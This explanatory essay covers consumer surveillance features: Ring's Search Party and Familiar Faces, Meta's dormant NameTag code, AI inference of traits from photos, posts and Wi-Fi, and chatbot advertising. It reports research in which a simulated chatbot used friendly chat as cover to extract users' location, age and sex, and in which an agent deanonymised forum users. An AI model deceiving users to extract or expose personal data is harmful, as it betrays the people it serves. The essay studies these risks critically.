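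Ring turned Search Party on by default, according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. People who had bought a camera to watch their own porch therefore joined a neighbourhood search unless they found the setting and turned it off. Ring stresses that customers decide whether to share a clip, but they make that decision after its software has searched their footage on a neighbour's behalf.

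In early February 2026 Ring let people without a Ring camera start Search Party searches too, and on 8 February it advertised the feature during the Super Bowl. Search Party had attracted only some attention in October, but the advertisement caused what 404 Media calls "extreme backlash". Viewers could easily imagine the same cameras being used to look for a person.

Later that month, 404 Media published parts of an email that Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had sent to all employees soon after the launch. He wrote that Ring had introduced Search Party "first for finding dogs". In a longer extract in TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, he wrote that he expected Search Party's foundation to become one of Ring's most important technologies, and that he could now see a future in which the company could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". TechRadar explains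 that critics took this to mean searching for people because dogs don't commit crimes.

Ring replied that Siminoff was describing the long-term potential of several features working together, and that no single feature was designed to eliminate crime. It said Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people". A spokesperson added that Siminoff writes such emails knowing they may become public. Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026) guesses that Ring almost certainly has no plans for mass surveillance, but adds that Ring would be unlikely to announce such plans if it had them.

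The email shows that Ring's founder, Siminoff, wanted to build on Search Party and connected it with crime from the beginning. This is evidence that any later expansion would be deliberate. But he didn't mention searching for people, and he may have been thinking of something similar to Community Requests, an existing Ring feature that lets police ask residents for footage.

Ring's answer about biometrics is more convincing about the current software than about the future. A model that matches dogs can't recognise a human face, so Ring would need a different model to search for people. But it would not need more cameras or a new way to contact their owners, because Search Party has already connected them.

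### The cancelled link with Flock

Ring also planned to connect Community Requests to Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for police forces and other customers. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) reported the partnership that October. The partnership would have let police forces ask Ring owners for video through Flock's software, and the owners could have refused.

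The companies cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026, four days after the Super Bowl. Ring said the work would have taken far more time and resources than it had expected, and that Flock had received no customer videos because the link had never launched. According to TechRadar, worries about police misuse arguably forced the decision. The timing fits that explanation, but the project may also have required too much work, and bad publicity may have made it easier to abandon.

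Here the intention is certain, since both companies had announced it, but customers' cameras never gained the capability. Community Requests itself continued.

### Familiar Faces and the people it scans

In December 2025 Ring began offering American customers Familiar Faces, which recognises regular visitors. Once an owner has labelled a face, the doorbell's alerts can name the visitor instead of reporting "a person" at the door. Unlike Search Party, Familiar Faces is off until the owner turns it on. According to Amazon's British announcement, cited in Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, an owner can store up to 50 profiles, and Ring prompts owners to get visitors' explicit consent where the law requires it.

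The owner's choice doesn't protect visitors, because the software must analyse a face before it can tell whether the face is familiar. Senator Edward Markey raised this objection before the launch and urged Amazon to abandon the feature. He also asked how long Amazon would keep the data and whether police could get it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the feature would scan postal workers, children and passers-by.

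According to Ring's support pages, Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without recognition and any profile after 180. Those limits work well for someone who visits once but do little for a courier who comes every week, because each visit seems to restart the 30 days. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in ten had Familiar Faces turned on, cameras at 15 homes would scan a driver's face in a single shift.

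SmarterArticles, citing CNET, reports that the companies offering such features say the data stays on the device. That appears to be wrong for Ring, which stores encrypted profiles in the cloud, according to its support pages. Whether Amazon could read them or hand them to the police depends on who holds the encryption keys.

On 1 June 2026, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in a federal court in Washington state. He alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature collected his facial data without his consent when he visited friends and relatives. He wants at least $5 million for a proposed class of everyone in the United States whose facial data the feature collected. His claims rely on general laws about privacy, consumer protection and computer crime, mostly from Virginia.

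Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which have laws on biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person). The Illinois law, the best known, requires a company to get written consent before it collects a faceprint, and lets people sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company broke the law intentionally or recklessly. Sigwalt argues that the feature's absence from these places shows that Ring could protect people elsewhere and chooses not to. The absence does show that Ring can limit a feature by location, but not that Ring broke the law in Virginia, where the rules are different.

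Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that general state laws can't create biometric rights that legislators never approved (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). Visitors would have difficulty proving that Ring processed their faces because Ring and its customers hold the records. The people who sued Google over Gemini faced the same difficulty. The second argument is stronger, because Illinois would have had less reason to pass a law specifically for faceprints if general laws like Virginia's already covered them.

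Ring advertises Familiar Faces as a feature that works on people, so the company's intent is clear. The open questions are whose faces the feature has scanned and whether those people have any legal rights against Ring.

### Where Ring stood in November 2026

By early November 2026, SmarterArticles had counted three proposed class actions over doorbells and cameras that recognise faces. Sigwalt's is against Amazon, and the other two are against Google over its Nest products. Despite the lawsuits, Apple announced its own cameras and a video doorbell with face recognition in October.

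Ring's Neighbours service, where residents share information about local incidents, arrived in Britain in October. Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, asks whether it could make community watch groups an extension of police surveillance. In November Ring announced that it would sell an indoor camera drone, an idea it first made public in 2020. Guariglia and Budington (2026), in *Amazon Ring’s New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, write that it flies along preset paths and also takes off when a sensor or alarm is triggered. People have to buy the drone, so it isn't a hidden update, but it means a door sensor that once only sounded an alarm can now send a camera through the house.

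Ring now has a neighbourhood search that works across many homes and face recognition that works within one customer's account. None of this shows that Ring has combined the two. On the invented street, a neighbour could follow Anna to a clinic because the scheme combined both functions, letting him search other people's cameras for a face he had labelled. A reviewer would want to know what keeps Ring's two features separate, and whether Ring could remove that barrier with an update.

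### Meta's plan to put names to faces

Ring announced its new features. Meta's became public through leaks and an examination of its code.

In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was developing face recognition for its smart glasses and might launch it that year, based on internal documents. Employees called the feature NameTag. Meta was considering whether the feature should recognise people the wearer already knew through a Meta service, and perhaps also strangers with public accounts on services such as Instagram. Meta responded that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything.

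One document from May 2025 described a plan to offer NameTag first to attendees of a conference for the blind and later to the general public. Meta did not carry out the plan that year. A blind person could benefit greatly from knowing who has just walked into a room, so the plan may have been a sensible way to start with the people who needed the feature most. It would also have given Meta a sympathetic example to show the public. Meta could have had both motives, and it's impossible to tell from the plan alone which mattered more.

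Another document is harder to defend because it proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when civil-society groups that might attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. In March, 64 organisations quoted this passage in a joint letter opposing the feature, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The passage shows that someone at the company expected strong objections and wanted to launch when fewer people would be free to make them, though it doesn't show that Meta intended to spy on anyone.

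### What the dormant code could do

On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already inside Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* summarises the findings. Meta had begun adding the components in January, before the newspaper report and months before any public acknowledgement of them. Customers couldn't turn the feature on.

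The app contained three AI models, which would have worked in sequence on pictures from the glasses:

1. The first model detects a face in the picture.
2. The second crops the picture to that face.
3. The third encodes the cropped face as a faceprint.

According to EFF, which examined the app, each faceprint consists of 2,048 numbers. The app would compare a new faceprint with those stored on the wearer's phone. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists of numbers, and software of this kind reports a match when two lists are similar enough, by a standard the designer chooses. If the standard is too loose, the app will identify strangers as friends, and if it is too strict, the app will fail to recognise a friend in poor light. After a match, the wearer would have seen an alert reading "Person recognised".

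If each number in a faceprint needs four bytes, one faceprint takes about 8 kilobytes, and a phone could hold 100,000 of them in roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Storage would therefore not have limited NameTag to a wearer's friends. Its uses depended mainly on whose faceprints Meta or the wearer put on the phone. The same three models could help a wearer remember the names of 50 friends or, with faceprints from every public profile in a town, identify strangers on the bus.

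Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) reports that a May version of the app called the face-recognition feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met". Meta said it was "not building a central face database". But that doesn't rule out separate databases on customers' phones, and Meta wouldn't tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use.

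The most worrying part was a folder for unrecognised faces, which WIRED found the app would crop, index and store on the phone for later processing. Suppose a wearer passed a woman at a bus stop on Monday, then met her at a party on Friday and saved her name. The app could then use the stored faceprint to link her name to Monday's encounter. WIRED didn't report that NameTag had such a function, but the folder would have held the data for it. Meta didn't say how long the app would keep these faces or whether it would send them to Meta's servers.

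Outside researchers confirmed the findings in two ways. EFF used static analysis (reading a program's code without running it), which established that the code was in the app but not that it worked. Another researcher, whose test EFF describes, connected a phone to a computer, put the app into a developer mode and added a face to its database by hand. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

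That test is the best evidence that NameTag was a working but latent capability, not just a few abandoned files. But it was only one test, and EFF doesn't report how often the system made mistakes. The test also took technical skill, so an ordinary wearer could not have repeated it through the menus. Meta could have made NameTag available to everyone with another update.

The app had more than 50 million downloads, but using that figure would exaggerate the number of people affected, because Meta AI is also a general chatbot and many people who download it don't own the glasses. Without the glasses' camera, the models on their phones had nothing to recognise.

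### Meta's denials and the removal of the code

Before WIRED published its report, Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, said he couldn't answer questions about how NameTag would work because "the feature does not exist". Another spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, called the findings "merely evidence" that Meta was exploring such features. Daniels said Meta had shipped nothing to consumers, had made no final decision and would be fully transparent about any launch. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest".

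Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a feature. If a feature is something customers can use, then NameTag did not exist, but Meta had already sent its models, alert and folder to customers' phones. "Nothing has shipped" was therefore true of the service but not of the software, and someone deciding whether to buy the glasses would want to know about both.

On 5 June, the day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the models, the alert or the folder. A few fragments remained, including a label in an internal menu and a link that would have opened a recognised person's profile. Three days later Stone described NameTag as "purely exploratory". Meta didn't say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned the removal before the report.

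In a second article, EFF warned that the removal did not mean Meta had permanently changed its mind, and noted that Meta refused to say whether NameTag would return or what the company had done with any data from internal tests. Meta could put the code back as quickly as it took it out. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts used a similar argument to call for stronger laws. The state's House of Representatives had just unanimously passed a privacy bill that would let people sue companies, but the bill had not yet become law.

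The leaked documents and the code are strong evidence that Meta was seriously preparing to launch face recognition. A company doesn't usually write an alert for customers, choose a friendly name and distribute three models for a feature it is only exploring. Meta could still have decided against a launch, since companies often build features they never release. There is no public evidence that any customer used NameTag to identify someone, or that Meta received faceprints from customers' phones.

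### The lawsuit over the photos behind NameTag

A proposed class action in federal court in Illinois accuses Meta of using people's photos to develop NameTag, a facial recognition system for its smart glasses. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, September 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say Meta extracted biometric information from photos on Facebook and Instagram for the system. The plaintiffs are two men, one from Illinois and one from California, and a child of each, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). They allege that Meta used pictures of users and non-users to train and test NameTag, and created identifiers that could name people seen through the glasses.

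It matters which of these things Meta did, if it did either. A company can train a model to tell faces apart without keeping a list of whose faces it used. Creating an identifier for each person is more serious, because the glasses could then name someone who had never met the wearer. WIRED found that Meta had a model for making faceprints, but did not establish whose photos it was trained on.

The plaintiffs also argue that Meta's image generators retain facial information from the photos used to train them. They want damages and an order to stop the alleged practices. Sumsub reported in September that the court had not certified the proposed classes. A separate suit, covered by Hong, concerns the alleged use of footage from the glasses to train AI and does not depend on NameTag.

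### Expansions that companies dropped or limited

Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but decided against it, citing technical difficulties and ethical concerns, according to The New York Times. That November it also shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photos and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints. It had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas another $1.4 billion. Meta's glasses app contained face-recognition code five years after the 2021 decisions, which on their own might have suggested restraint.

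Ring's history is similar. In January 2024 it removed a tool that let police publicly request footage in its Neighbors app, and privacy campaigners welcomed the decision. In 2025 it introduced Community Requests, which again let police ask residents for footage. A company that removes a function may later bring it back, especially if its cameras are still installed at people's homes.

Some products do not gain surveillance functions after sale. In 2013 Google said it would not approve face-recognition apps for Glass, its early camera glasses, and it had not changed that policy when it stopped selling them to the general public in 2015. This is good evidence that a maker can leave a technically possible function unused, although Glass was not on sale long enough to show whether Google would have kept the restriction in the long run.

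In August 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos being uploaded to its storage service for known images of child sexual abuse. Part of the check would have run on the iPhone, so an update would have made phones that people already owned capable of reporting them. Before the software was released, security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

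The cases suggest that publicity and law affect whether products gain surveillance functions. Ring gave up the Flock link after a public argument, Meta removed NameTag's code the day after a news report, and Familiar Faces isn't available where biometric laws are strict. This is a reason to expect less restraint where there is little public scrutiny, but also a reason not to treat expansion as inevitable.

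### Why two prominent cases give no rate

The Ring and Meta cases don't show how often cameras or glasses gain surveillance functions after sale, because people hear mainly about products that somebody investigates, and a doorbell whose functions never change doesn't make the news. For the same reason, the Urban VPN case doesn't show how many free apps are covers for data collection. If reporters found ten products with added surveillance functions, that would be 10% of a market with 100 products but only 0.1% of one with 10,000.

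Undercounting is a problem here too. If Meta had kept NameTag's models on its own servers, WIRED might have found only a menu label.

Even a complete list of updates would not settle the matter, because researchers would first have to decide what to count.

| Function | Could customers' products do it? | Did the company plan it? | Have customers used it on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Party for dogs | Yes | Yes | No, according to Ring |
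| Search Party for people | No evidence | Critics infer it from the email; Ring denies it | No evidence |
| Ring's link with Flock | No | Yes, then cancelled | No |
| Familiar Faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NameTag | Yes, in one researcher's test | Leaked documents describe a launch; Meta says it had not decided | No evidence |

The number of surveillance functions added after sale depends on the definition. Familiar Faces is the only one that customers have used on people. Counting installed capabilities adds NameTag, and counting plans adds the Flock link as well. Search Party for dogs is debatable under any definition, because it watches animals but gets people used to cameras that search together.

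A useful study would sample products on the day they went on sale, before anyone knew how they would change. It would keep a copy of each version of their software and record every change in what they could sense, recognise or share over perhaps five years. San Diego now requires a similar yearly list of changes for the city's own surveillance technology. For consumer products, the study would still miss changes on the makers' servers unless the makers had to report them.

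## What can AI models infer from data already collected?

A company that has stored years of recordings, photos or messages can run a better model on them and learn things that no software could have extracted when the data was collected. This happens on the company's servers and leaves customers' devices unchanged, so nobody could detect it from a list of the devices' sensors or their update history.

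Salha-Galvan and Xu say "inferential leakage" occurs when a personalised system infers sensitive facts that it doesn't need for its task. They don't object to inference in general.

### From a photo album to an income

Suppose a woman lets a photo-printing app see the pictures on her phone. Phones often store the coordinates of each photo, and a program could use them to estimate her income in four steps:

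1. It groups the photos by place. Most of those from evenings and weekends share one spot, which is probably her home.
2. It uses a map database to turn the coordinates into a street address.
3. It looks up average incomes in the area, which many governments publish.
4. It guesses that she earns about as much as her neighbours.

Older software could do all of this. A current model can also analyze the pictures, and a screenshot of an application for food benefits is much better evidence of income than an address. Without such evidence, inferring her income from her address is weak. If 70% of households in the area earn more than $100,000, the guess that she lives in one of them will be wrong three times in ten. Even if the guess is right, she may be renting a room in someone else's house.

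Phone records can reveal a person's health problems without the content of any call. In 2016 the Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell described a volunteer who received a long call from a cardiology group and short calls from a pharmacy, and who phoned a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Each call has several possible explanations, but together they strongly suggest a heart condition.

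### What people's writing reveals

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal details about a writer from ordinary text. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, guessed that the writer lived in Melbourne, where some junctions have hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

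One study gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal traits. GPT-4's first guess was right 85% of the time overall, and its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand, and estimated that a model did the work 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost.

The researchers didn't ask the users, so they counted an answer as right if it matched their own reading of the comments. This means GPT-4 read clues nearly as well as a careful person, who could also be mistaken. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal the traits GPT-4 was inferring.

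After standard software had deleted places, names, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still inferred 55% of locations correctly. *Beyond PII* (2025) explains that such tools miss implicit clues, such as a landmark that gives away the city. A company that strips names from chats before reusing them may therefore leave in clues that reveal a good deal about the customer.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that used friendly conversation as cover for trying to learn where users lived, their age and their sex. It guessed 59% of these traits correctly. But GPT-4 also played the users, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much real people would reveal.

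By 2026, models could often work out a person's name from a profile. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the identifying details and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide.

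The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists and appears to have succeeded with nine, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. Whoever redacted the transcripts had to anticipate what later models could infer from a description of someone's research.

Nobody knows how well these results carry over to smart speakers. *SPARC* (2026) reports that existing test collections consist of written posts, not transcribed speech. A request for a ten-minute timer reveals less than an argument on Reddit, but a speaker may receive thousands of requests from the same household.

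### Ten photos and a calendar

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, September 2026) tested what AI could infer from data on people's own phones. The researchers paid 465 American adults $15 each to install an app called PRIVA-SEE and give it access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos.

The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and anything in a folder with a name like "private". Two Llama models from 2024 then drafted guesses about sensitive matters such as health, politics and relationships. A further step picked the five guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct, and the participant rated each one. The analysis took less than three minutes on average.

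Participants called 49% of the guesses accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. They called 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. These are some of the guesses they confirmed:

| On the phone | What the model inferred |
|---|---|
| A calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta | The user has ADHD and takes medication for it |
| A contact at a children's genetics clinic | The user, or someone close to them, has a child with a genetic condition |
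| A calendar entry with a relative's name and "Ultrasound" | The user's sister-in-law is pregnant |
| A calendar entry about applying for nutrition benefits | Someone in the household may be short of money |

About a quarter of the guesses were about "the user or someone close to them", so one person's permission can expose family members who never installed the app, such as the sister-in-law.

Wrong assumptions about income accounted for a third of the errors. The models often assumed that someone in a well-off area was well off, and the last step in the photo-album example is weak for the same reason. Another 12% of the errors were details that were true of someone else. For example, one participant was said to have a close connection to a horse, but the person standing next to it in the photos was the participant's daughter.

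Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which data brokers were right about people's sex and age bracket only 24% of the time. The comparison favors PRIVA-SEE because it could choose its best guesses, while the brokers had to answer a set question. A guess about "you or someone close to you" is also easier to get right than a guess about "you". But a large company could use better models and every photo on the phone, so the researchers are probably right that industry could do better.

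Afterwards, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions. But they were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses and only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Many people apparently dislike wrong guesses about them more than accurate ones, at least when the guess is about something like their job.

### How a router can detect a person

AI models can infer things from Wi-Fi signals that are far removed from the signals' purpose. A router sends data on many slightly different frequencies at once, and each transmission begins with a pattern that is also stored on the receiving device. Walls, furniture and bodies reflect, weaken and delay the signal. The receiver compares the pattern that arrives with the stored one and uses the differences to correct errors in the data.

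When somebody walks through the room, those differences change. Software can learn which changes mean that a person is moving, and perhaps which are typical of one person's walk.

Many newer devices also send the router a compressed report of the differences so that it can aim its signal at them. The devices don't encrypt these reports, so anyone in range can record them without the network password. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) used the reports to recognise people as they walked past. *WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) and *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) each used more detailed signal measurements from an existing collection, and the subjects in *ARGUS* hardly moved.

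| Experiment | People | What they did | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avola and colleagues | 14 | Took a short walk | 95.5% |
| Todt and colleagues | 161 | Walked a set path | 99.5% |
| Bhatia and colleagues | 154 | Mostly stayed still | 79% after 6 seconds, 85% after a minute |

These figures come from favourable conditions. In all three experiments, the software already had recordings of each person and only had to pick the right person. Todt and colleagues also asked people not to wear baggy clothes or heels. Each person took part for no more than an hour, so the test doesn't show whether the system would recognise them a month later.

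Carrying a crate or a backpack made little difference to their system's accuracy, but accuracy was mostly below 5% when the researchers trained the system on signals from one position of the receiving device and tested it on another. Bhatia and colleagues likewise report that their system was only moderately good at rejecting strangers and did badly in unfamiliar rooms.

When the software picked the wrong person from a six-second recording, it chose someone with the next number on the participant list 62% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. If the researchers who made the recordings numbered people in order of arrival, the software may have partly recognised the conditions in the room that day rather than the person.

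Home internet companies already sell simpler motion detection. Comcast offers WiFi Motion to American customers with certain routers. The customer chooses up to three stationary devices, such as a printer or a television, and gets an alert when something disturbs the signal between them and the router. Comcast's terms let it disclose information from the feature in a police investigation without further notice to the customer. Plume's software, which other internet providers offer their customers, also detects motion.

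*Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) warns that signal data released for detecting activity or breathing may contain enough information to identify people, though neither company sells its feature as a way to tell who is moving. A provider that kept the raw measurements could therefore try to identify people later with a better model. If it kept only the times when something moved, it couldn't, but a year of those times would still show when the house is usually empty.

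Blocking this kind of sensing is difficult. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), most defences offer no formal guarantee and often make the router worse at aiming its signal. Todt and colleagues found that even removing many of the reports hardly reduced their method's accuracy.

### Advertising based on AI conversations

Companies have also begun using what people tell chatbots to choose which advertisements to show them. Under a policy Meta introduced in December 2025, someone who talks to its AI assistant about hiking might see advertisements for boots. People can adjust their advertising preferences, but the only way to keep their chats out of the system is not to use the assistant.

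Meta says it does not choose advertisements using conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership.

OpenAI announced advertisements for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States the next month, on users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan. It said it would choose advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation and, unless users turned personalisation off, by their past chats. It promised that advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers. It excluded users it believed to be under 18 and said advertisements would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

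These exclusions are useful, but they work by topic, and a model can infer facts about one topic from conversations about another. For example, someone who never mentions coeliac disease may ask for gluten-free recipes every week. Whether those requests count as conversations about health depends on the company's definition, which outsiders can't check. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what a model can reveal about a person may build up over repeated conversations, so filtering each chat separately could miss what many chats reveal together.

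Keeping chats from advertisers doesn't keep every conclusion drawn from them private. Salha-Galvan and Xu use "behavioural leakage" to mean what other people can learn from a system's personalised output. For example, a colleague who sees pram advertisements on someone's laptop may learn about a pregnancy without reading any messages.

### Accuracy in the laboratory and at scale

Experiments like these may exaggerate what would work on millions of people. In the Wi-Fi experiments, for example, accuracy collapsed when a receiver moved. *FuseFi* (2025), which used Wi-Fi to recognise activities rather than people, also did worse on anyone missing from its training data. However, five to ten labelled examples of each activity from a new user raised its accuracy above 90%, and a company could ask customers for such examples when they set up their devices.

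The objection is less convincing for text. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they tuned the system so that nine in ten of its answers were right. It found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. If the trend continued, it would find about 27% among 100 million. Every person in the test had an account to find, which a real investigator couldn't assume. Still, finding a quarter of the targets among 100 million people would be alarming.

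How much accuracy matters also depends on the use. Suppose a speaker company has 100,000 customers, and 1% of them have an illness with a distinctive cough. Its model detects 90% of the sick customers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag 900 sick people and 4,950 healthy ones, so about 85% of those flagged would be well. An insurer that raised premiums for everyone flagged would treat thousands of people unfairly. The list would still be useful for advertising cough medicine, because it would contain sick people at about 15 times the normal rate.

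Researchers have studied how AI models infer people's traits from existing data far less than its importance warrants. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that only 5.8% dealt with this.

### Whether deletion and on-device processing set a limit

The most reliable defence against future models is to leave no data for them to analyse. Deleting even some of it helps, because people are easier to identify from more data. In another test by Lermen and colleagues, the system tried to match people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others. It matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

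Companies can keep some chats that are supposed to be deleted, though. Mireshghallah and Li found in autumn 2025 that OpenAI kept ChatGPT's "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. Google kept Gemini conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Anthropic could keep chats that its safety software had flagged for up to two years. In May 2025 a judge also ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and its duty to preserve newly deleted chats lasted until September.

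A company can also delete a recording but keep what it inferred from it. If it has already labeled a customer "probably pregnant", deleting the conversation does little to protect her privacy unless the company also deletes the label.

Processing data on the device keeps the raw material away from the company, so the company can't analyse it again later with a better model. Mireshghallah and Li note that recent phones can run models with about seven billion parameters. The models in PRIVA-SEE were at least ten times that size, so a phone may miss clues that a data centre would catch, but phones and small models are both improving. On-device processing protects people only if the conclusions stay on the device too. A phone that read its owner's calendar and uploaded only the word "diabetes" would send almost no data but still reveal a health condition.

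## Can an evaluation find everything a product can do?

An evaluator who asked what a model might conclude from a phone's calendar would probably have thought of the "diabetes" risk. Examining each part of a product this way can uncover many of its abilities, but not all, because people keep discovering abilities that the makers of those parts never imagined. In 2014, researchers from Stanford and the Israeli company Rafael showed that a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, also responds slightly to nearby speech. They could sometimes tell from its readings which digit someone had spoken. Android apps could read the gyroscope without asking for permission, so even a complete list of an app's permissions would not have revealed this risk.

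### Five steps for evaluating a product

1. List the product's sensors, radios, AI models and permissions, the organisations that receive its data, and whoever has the right to update it. Include parts that are switched off.
2. Write down what the user, the maker, third parties and the state could each do with those parts, alone and in combination.
3. Estimate what each action would cost in money, time and skill, and whether the people affected would notice.
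4. Compare the results with the advertised purpose, and mark everything the purpose doesn't need.
5. Name the changes that would call for a new evaluation.

Without the third step, an ordinary phone and a hidden bug would look much the same on paper.

### A bedside speaker with radar

Suppose a company sells a bedside speaker that plays music, answers questions and sounds an alarm that stops only when its owner gets out of bed. A small radar detects whether anyone is in the bed. The evaluator's list might look like this:

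- **Sensors:** the radar, two microphones and a light sensor
- **Radios:** Wi-Fi and Bluetooth
- **Models:** a wake-word detector and a presence detector on the speaker, and speech recognition in the cloud
- **Permissions:** location and Bluetooth, for the phone app
- **Recipients:** the maker, its cloud host and an analytics company
- **Updates:** the maker can replace any of the software overnight without asking

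The radar can detect far more than the alarm requires. A sleeper's chest moves a few millimetres with each breath, and this kind of radar can measure that movement. Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside display released in 2021, used one to track breathing during sleep. The hypothetical speaker's software reduces the radar signal to one label a minute, "occupied" or "empty", and the maker keeps the labels for a year.

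A year of those answers fits into about 66 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. Recording breathing would take more space. If the speaker measured the position of the chest 20 times a second and used two bytes each time, eight hours of sleep would take about 1.15 megabytes. Each night's data from 100,000 customers would total about 115 gigabytes, which a company could store for a few dollars a month.

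| Who | What they could do | What it would take | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | See when someone got into or out of bed | A tap in the app | Nobody in the bed |
| Maker | Measure breathing every night | One update | Nobody, unless an outsider examined the software or its traffic |
| Analytics company | Work out which nights the owner is away | The usage reports it already receives | Nobody |
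| Thief | Learn when the bedroom is usually empty | The owner's password | The owner, if the maker sends login alerts |
| Police | Get a year of bedtimes | A legal order to the maker | The owner, unless the order is secret |

The evaluator can see the harm in the first row only by combining it with what the owner already knows. Ben owns the speaker and is away for a week for work. The app shows him that somebody got into the bed at 11.40 on Tuesday night and left it at 2.15. The radar can't identify his wife, but she is the only other person with a key, so Ben can infer that it was probably her.

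The alarm only needs the radar to detect whether the bed is occupied, for perhaps ten minutes each morning, which is less than 1% of the day. The evaluator could therefore recommend that the radar run only while the alarm is sounding, and that the speaker discard each result immediately. If the company replied that customers might like a sleep diary, it would be proposing a different product, which the evaluator would judge by a different advertised purpose.

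The evaluator would ask for a new review if the company did any of the following:

- made the radar report anything beyond "occupied" or "empty"
- turned on a dormant part or changed a default setting
- sent the data to a new recipient or kept it for longer
- linked the speaker to other devices or accounts
- sold the business or its data

An evaluator can get these estimates wrong, but they give the company specific claims to dispute, such as that an update would be enough to measure breathing.

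### Comparing what an app's description promises with its code

Researchers have automated part of the fourth step for phone apps. WHYPER, which Rahul Pandita and colleagues presented in 2013, searched app descriptions for sentences that explained why an app needed a permission. A keyword search does this badly because it can mistake "Contact us with any questions" for a reason to read a contact list. WHYPER analysed the grammar of each sentence to find a resource, such as contacts, together with an action an app might perform on it. The researchers took these pairs from Android's technical documentation.

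WHYPER searches app descriptions for sentences that explain why an app needs a permission. In a test on 581 apps and three permissions (contacts, calendar and microphone), about 83% of the sentences it picked out did explain the permission, and it found about 82% of all the sentences that did. An app that requested the microphone without a sentence explaining why would deserve a closer look. But WHYPER didn't examine code, so a dishonest developer could pass its check by writing a plausible sentence.

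CHABADA, by Alessandra Gorla and colleagues (2014), compared apps' descriptions with their code. It sorted more than 22,500 apps into groups with similar descriptions, such as weather apps, and listed the sensitive functions that each app's code could call. It then flagged apps whose functions were unusual for their group. Weather apps normally look up a location, for example, so one that could also send text messages would be unusual. CHABADA flagged 56% of a set of known malicious apps without training on any malware, but it also flagged about 16% of the ordinary apps.

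This method can miss data collection in bundled products because it treats whatever similar apps do as normal. If most torch apps had sent their users' locations to advertisers, Brightest Flashlight would not have stood out.

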